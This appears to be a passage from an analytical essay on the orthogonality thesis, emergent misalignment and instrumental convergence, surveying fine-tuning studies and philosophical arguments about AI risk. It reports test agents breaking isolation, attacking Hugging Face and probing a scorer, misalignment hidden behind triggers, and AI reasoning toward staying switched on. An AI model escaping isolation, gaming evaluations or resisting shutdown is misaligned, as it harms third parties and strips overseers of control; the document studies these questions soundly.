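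Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark that measures bad behaviour separately from capability. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of harmful examples. For 12 of these sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, and the comparison models showed almost no emergent misalignment. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, which is evidence against the idea that a single setting turns a model from good to evil.

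The spread also has limits. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models on bad code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Before the fine-tuning, they measured how similarly the original model represented each test prompt and the training prompts. The closer the two were, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That figure is inflated because it comes from the part of the network where the relation was strongest, but the pattern also held in many other layers.

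They then rewrote some of the training data as code or as advice without changing its content, and this cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. If training had given the model an evil character, the format of the data wouldn't obviously matter. Similarity to the training examples explains the result better, and it also explains why a model's values can be linked without forming one coherent goal.

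Capability seems to affect how far the effects of such training spread. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 and found that larger models were more susceptible. Further training made the misaligned models much less harmful again. So a more capable model may generalize more broadly from its training without being any more likely to generalize towards good behavior than bad.

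### Capability or training effort

The evidence doesn't show a general correlation between capability and good goals. More capable models know more about ethics and have more consistent preferences, but a model can have both without having good goals. On tests of behaviour, the correlations are sometimes negative, sometimes positive and often close to zero. The clearest negative correlation on blackmail and leaking weakened when researchers added more models. These results fit the practical version of the thesis fairly well, as long as we don't take the thesis to mean that every mixture of values is equally easy to train.

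Even a strong correlation between capability and goals would be hard to interpret. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would make capability look beneficial. Capability would look harmful if those companies instead trained their models so heavily on completing tasks that the models learned to cut corners. Differences between developers suggest that these training choices matter a great deal, but developers also differ in their data, methods and customers.

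To separate the effects of capability and training effort, researchers would have to vary each while keeping the other fixed. They could train base models of several sizes on the same text, and teach every model to follow instructions and use tools in the same way. They would then give safety training to only some copies of each size. Finally, they would test all the copies in situations where breaking a rule helps, using only tasks that every size can complete, so that a lack of ability isn't mistaken for honesty.

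Suppose that the models broke rules in these shares of runs:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 40% | 40% |
| With the same safety training | 20% | 5% |

The top row shows that capability changes nothing by itself in this example, but it makes safety training work better. Companies mostly release models of the kind in the bottom row, and someone who saw only that row would conclude that capability itself improves behaviour. If the top row had fallen from 40% to 10%, capability would explain much of the improvement, which would cast serious doubt on the practical version.

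Researchers could also train some copies to pursue an odd but harmless goal, such as steering every conversation towards lighthouses. If larger models learned this goal as easily as smaller ones, and kept it in new situations without losing any ability, that would support the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. If larger models instead kept returning to the same few values whatever their training, that would support Aaronson's view that intelligence and goals are somewhat correlated.

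Fine-tuning experiments already do part of this, but most start from models that developers have already trained to be safe. The tests would also have to closely resemble real work, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Domingues and colleagues note that some attempts to remove emergent misalignment have only hidden it, producing models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

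## What the argument for AI risk needs from these concepts

The best-known argument that AI threatens human survival combines a claim about abilities with a claim about goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

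The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. But a machine could be out of our control, have an odd goal, such as counting grains of sand, and still leave us alone. To explain why it might not leave us alone, defenders of the argument add instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead to many of the same instrumental goals.

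### Why many goals might be dangerous

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has reason to gather resources, stay switched on and protect its goal. Everitt and colleagues list self-improvement as another of these shared instrumental goals. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers, all to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture linked to prime numbers.

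A simple count shows why machines with many different goals might prefer to stay on. Suppose the future could go in ten ways. One follows if the machine lets people switch it off, and it can bring about any of the other nine if it stays on. If its goal is equally likely to favour each of the ten, there is a 90% chance that it will prefer to stay on. But the figure depends on how we count the futures, and it falls to 50% if we treat the nine as minor variations on one. The calculation also assumes that goals are chosen at random, which isn't how developers choose them.

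In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine what agents with randomly selected desires would do. He finds that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve their desires and that keep more options open later. He thinks these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

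*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that we also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered don't support the conclusion that AI is dangerous. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. More computers might make a machine more likely to find a proof, but stealing them could get it shut down, so seizing a useful resource doesn't always promote the goal.

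An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence from real systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, said in an interview that the agents also worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful.

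This looks like instrumental convergence, because a narrow aim led the agents to seek information and freedom of action. Some gave up their own working environments to help others, as we would expect if they valued self-preservation only as a means. But this is one incident, and the agents may have picked up these habits in training instead of working out for themselves that such resources would be useful.

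### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon object that the two premises use different concepts of intelligence. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, which they take to include the full range of human cognitive abilities. One of these is the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. For example, a parent playing chess with a small child may decide that having a good time matters more than winning.

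The orthogonality thesis uses instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A chess program has this skill but cannot evaluate whether winning is a good goal. If both premises are about general intelligence, the AI can reflect on its goals, and Müller and Cannon doubt that it could still have just any goal. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the AI could do enough to threaten humanity. They conclude that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true.

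Müller and Cannon's main example is a superintelligent AI that wants to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI risk readily imagine it realising that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad, or that it is better to keep promises.

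Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He considers each of the four ways they had suggested a superintelligence might keep a destructive goal.

| Suggestion | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligence by definition outperforms us at ethical reasoning too |
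| It can reflect on them but doesn't | It would often reflect on instrumental goals and sometimes on final ones, perhaps depending on its design |
| It reflects but never revises its final goals | Nearly right, because it would revise them only in special situations |
| It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones | False, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

Most of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would revise its final goals. If a paperclip maximiser considered whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would result in, so it should nearly always keep the one it has. An exception would be if changing its goal resulted in more paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the maximiser changed its goal, and offer to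 maintain 10^17 paperclips if it did.

Häggström also answers the Go example. He grants that a superintelligence could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means winning fewer games, the claim is false, and a very intelligent system should be good at rejecting false claims. If it means less pleasure or more suffering in the world, the system could accept the claim and not care. On his view, all of the AI's intelligence serves one goal or another, so both premises can be about instrumental intelligence.

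He accepts that this reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on. He also sees some circularity in it. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow goal, and he answered that any AI that did so was never really a paperclip maximiser. His answer assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal of this sort, which is part of what he was defending.

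When critics raised similar points online, Müller and Cannon said they were trying to show only that this argument fails, not that AI poses no existential risk. They conceded that the first premise may not need an AI that would definitely be out of control. They also acknowledged that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that an agent may need some fixed goal to judge the others. But they maintained that anyone who relies on instrumental intelligence has to explain how it would work in the machines people are building. They also thought that if an AI did reflect on its goals, the result wouldn't be random.

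The result could be systematic and still bad for us. Another parent might play to win because they think the child needs to learn how harsh the world is. Both parents thought beyond the game, but they reached opposite conclusions because they cared about different things.

### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goals

Häggström's answer relies on goal-preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require goal-preservation. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence appeals only to means-rationality.

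In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She misses no cake while she has the goal, so they argue that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

This relates to a wider debate about instrumental rationality. If I intend to go to Paris and believe that I have to buy a ticket, it is incoherent not to intend to buy one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, a "wide-scope" requirement lets me fix this by intending to buy the ticket, giving up the trip, or no longer believing that I need a ticket. Critics object that these options aren't equally rational, and that changing the belief seems worst. The wide-scope view still allows people to become coherent by dropping a goal.

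The best reply to the timing problem adapts another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and fails to do something necessary to get one. It doesn't matter that she no longer cares on the second day.

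Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal if they will no longer have that goal when they fail. But people can be irrational before they fail. For example, someone who needs a ticket for tomorrow's train is irrational if she throws it away today.

Much depends on how an agent values the future. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and can make 10 today and 10 tomorrow. If it switches its goal tonight to baking cakes, it will make 10 paperclips today and 50 cakes tomorrow. The table gives one point for each paperclip or cake that counts.

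| How the agent scores its plans | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's results only | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Both days, by today's goal | 20 | 10 | Keep |
| Both days, by the goal it has on each day | 20 | 60 | Switch |

An agent that judges both today and tomorrow by today's goal will protect that goal. An agent that judges each day by the goal it has at the time will try to give itself goals that are easy to achieve. Someone who wants a useful machine for long projects has reason to avoid both this second kind of agent and one that ignores tomorrow, so goal-preservation may be common in practice even if rationality doesn't require it.

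Southan and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. Their paper weakens the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals, but it does much less to weaken the prediction that some dangerous agents will.

### Repairing the argument

Müller and Cannon are right that a careless version of the argument can use "intelligence" in two senses. We can avoid this by leaving the word out:

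1. People may build AI systems that are better than humanity at research, planning, persuasion and the other things that decide who has control.
2. Such a system could have a final goal that it would achieve best by disempowering or killing people.
3. Neither its abilities nor its developers can be relied on to prevent this.

If all three premises are true, there is a real risk. They all describe the same system, which can reflect on ethics without limit. So the equivocation can be removed, and Häggström's version arguably never contained it.

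The repair makes the argument harder to defend. It is easy to believe that a narrow planner like the factory system could have a terrible goal. The new second premise is that a system with very broad abilities could have one, even after reflecting on that goal. This premise faces the objections about moral knowledge and about goals that develop together with intelligence. Müller and Cannon's criticism is most useful here, because it shows that we can't infer what a broader mind would do from an example of a narrow planner. Whether reflection would change such a mind's goals is a factual and philosophical question that a better definition of "intelligence" can't resolve.

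### Which claims need a scale

The repaired argument has no premise about levels of intelligence. This matters because Müller, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the ethics of AI, criticises Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom for seeming to assume that intelligence is one-dimensional and that all intelligent agents fall in a total order. But a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people would be enough, as *If Anyone Builds It* argues. Häggström doesn't assume a total order either, because he counts an agent as more intelligent than before only if it dominates its earlier self.

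A single ability is enough to create some risks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of the company's safety framework, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. That rating would make sense even if Astra were bad at most office work. OpenAI restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities without having to decide whether Astra was an AGI or more intelligent than a person.

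An argument based on one ability also supports a narrower conclusion. A system that can break into power stations could do terrible damage, either because someone misuses it or because it pursues a bad goal of its own. To take lasting control from humanity, it would probably also need to plan over long periods, get money and equipment, and persuade or deceive people. An argument for that larger risk needs the system to have an advantage in several domains, but it doesn't need to combine those advantages into a single score.

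An intelligence explosion is different because it is a claim about how fast something grows. Bostrom expresses the idea roughly as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is a system's intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it grows, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve. Suppose that the system does the work itself, so O rises in proportion to I. If R stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If R also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate, with no explosion.

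The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that we have little reason to expect such fast growth to last. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and huge increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance. Bottlenecks also limit growth. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a research project 100 times faster, but the other 20% consists of experiments that nobody can speed up. The project then takes 0.8/100 + 0.2 = 0.208 of the original time, so it is less than five times as fast.

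Even a complete ranking of systems wouldn't be enough to identify an intelligence explosion. Suppose five generations of AI score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on one measure. Another measure, the base-2 logarithm of the first, gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both put the systems in the same order, but growth accelerates on the first and is steady on the second. To say which is right, we need a measure on which equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in intelligence.

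Good's version needs only that each machine can design a better one. But each generation could beat the last on every test by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, without any machine ever scoring more than 20 points above the first. People who expect an explosion could measure something else, such as how long AI takes to complete a given research project. They would then not need a scale of intelligence, but they would still have to show that progress on their measure would lead to dangerous abilities.

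| Claim | Comparison it requires |
|---|---|
| AI could cause a disaster through hacking | A threshold in one domain |
| AI could take control from people | An advantage in the domains that decide who has control |
| AI could become superintelligent in Bostrom's sense | Superiority to people in virtually all domains of interest |
| AI's intelligence will grow explosively | A measure with meaningful distances |

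Slower improvement could still be dangerous. Thorstad's criticism mainly affects arguments in which AI overtakes us too quickly for anyone to react. It does less to weaken an argument in which people spend decades building systems that eventually outperform them.

### What orthogonality adds

If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't assume that a highly intelligent AI would have good goals, but we still don't know how likely bad goals are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people build AI capable of taking control, and a 50% chance that nobody could stop such a system if it had a dangerous goal. If the chance that it has one is 2%, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5%. If the chance is 80%, the overall risk is 20%. The possibility version of the thesis is compatible with both figures.

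*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the familiar complaint that people slide from this version to a stronger one and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. The complaint is fair against people who offer no other evidence, but many who expect a catastrophe do give other reasons. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, for instance, argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours, that instrumental convergence suggests they will seek power, and that attempts to align AI have so far been uninspiring. These are claims about the systems people will build, so evidence from training can support or weaken them.

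The argument also needs less than the thesis, which holds that almost any goal could go with high intelligence. It requires only that at least one dangerous goal could, and that developers might produce a system with that goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the thesis and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", but still describes the instrumental goals that language models might develop as a potentially fatal problem.

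Even if orthogonality were false, the goals a highly intelligent AI could still have might be bad for us. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, considers the possibility that an AI's goals change as it reflects until they settle at one of a moderate number of end points. Some of these would be good for us and some would not. Developers would then have to find out where each starting goal leads and choose one that ends well.

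### Many services instead of one agent

The repaired argument still assumes that a single system has both the dangerous abilities and the dangerous goal. Eric Drexler questions this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thinks advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a limited task such as translating a document, designing a chip or checking another service's work. Some services would develop new ones. Together, the services could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence, including improving AI, without being one agent with long-term goals of its own.

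On this view the orthogonality thesis could be true but matter much less. A service can design a bridge far better than any engineer and still stop when the design is finished. It has no reason to take over the world if it has no goal beyond the current task. People could also compare designs from several services before building one, which makes it harder for a single faulty system to do much harm.

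However, companies have reasons to build agents. A customer may prefer one system that runs a whole software project for weeks to a collection of services that need instructions at every step. Services that pass work to one another might also together pursue an aim that none of them would have pursued alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been set up to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were agents rather than Drexler's limited services, so the incident doesn't refute his proposal, but it shows that separation can fail unless somebody enforces it.

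Drexler's proposal helps least with misuse. A service that finds security flaws, reports them and then stops has no dangerous goal of its own, but a criminal with access to it can exploit the flaws it reports.
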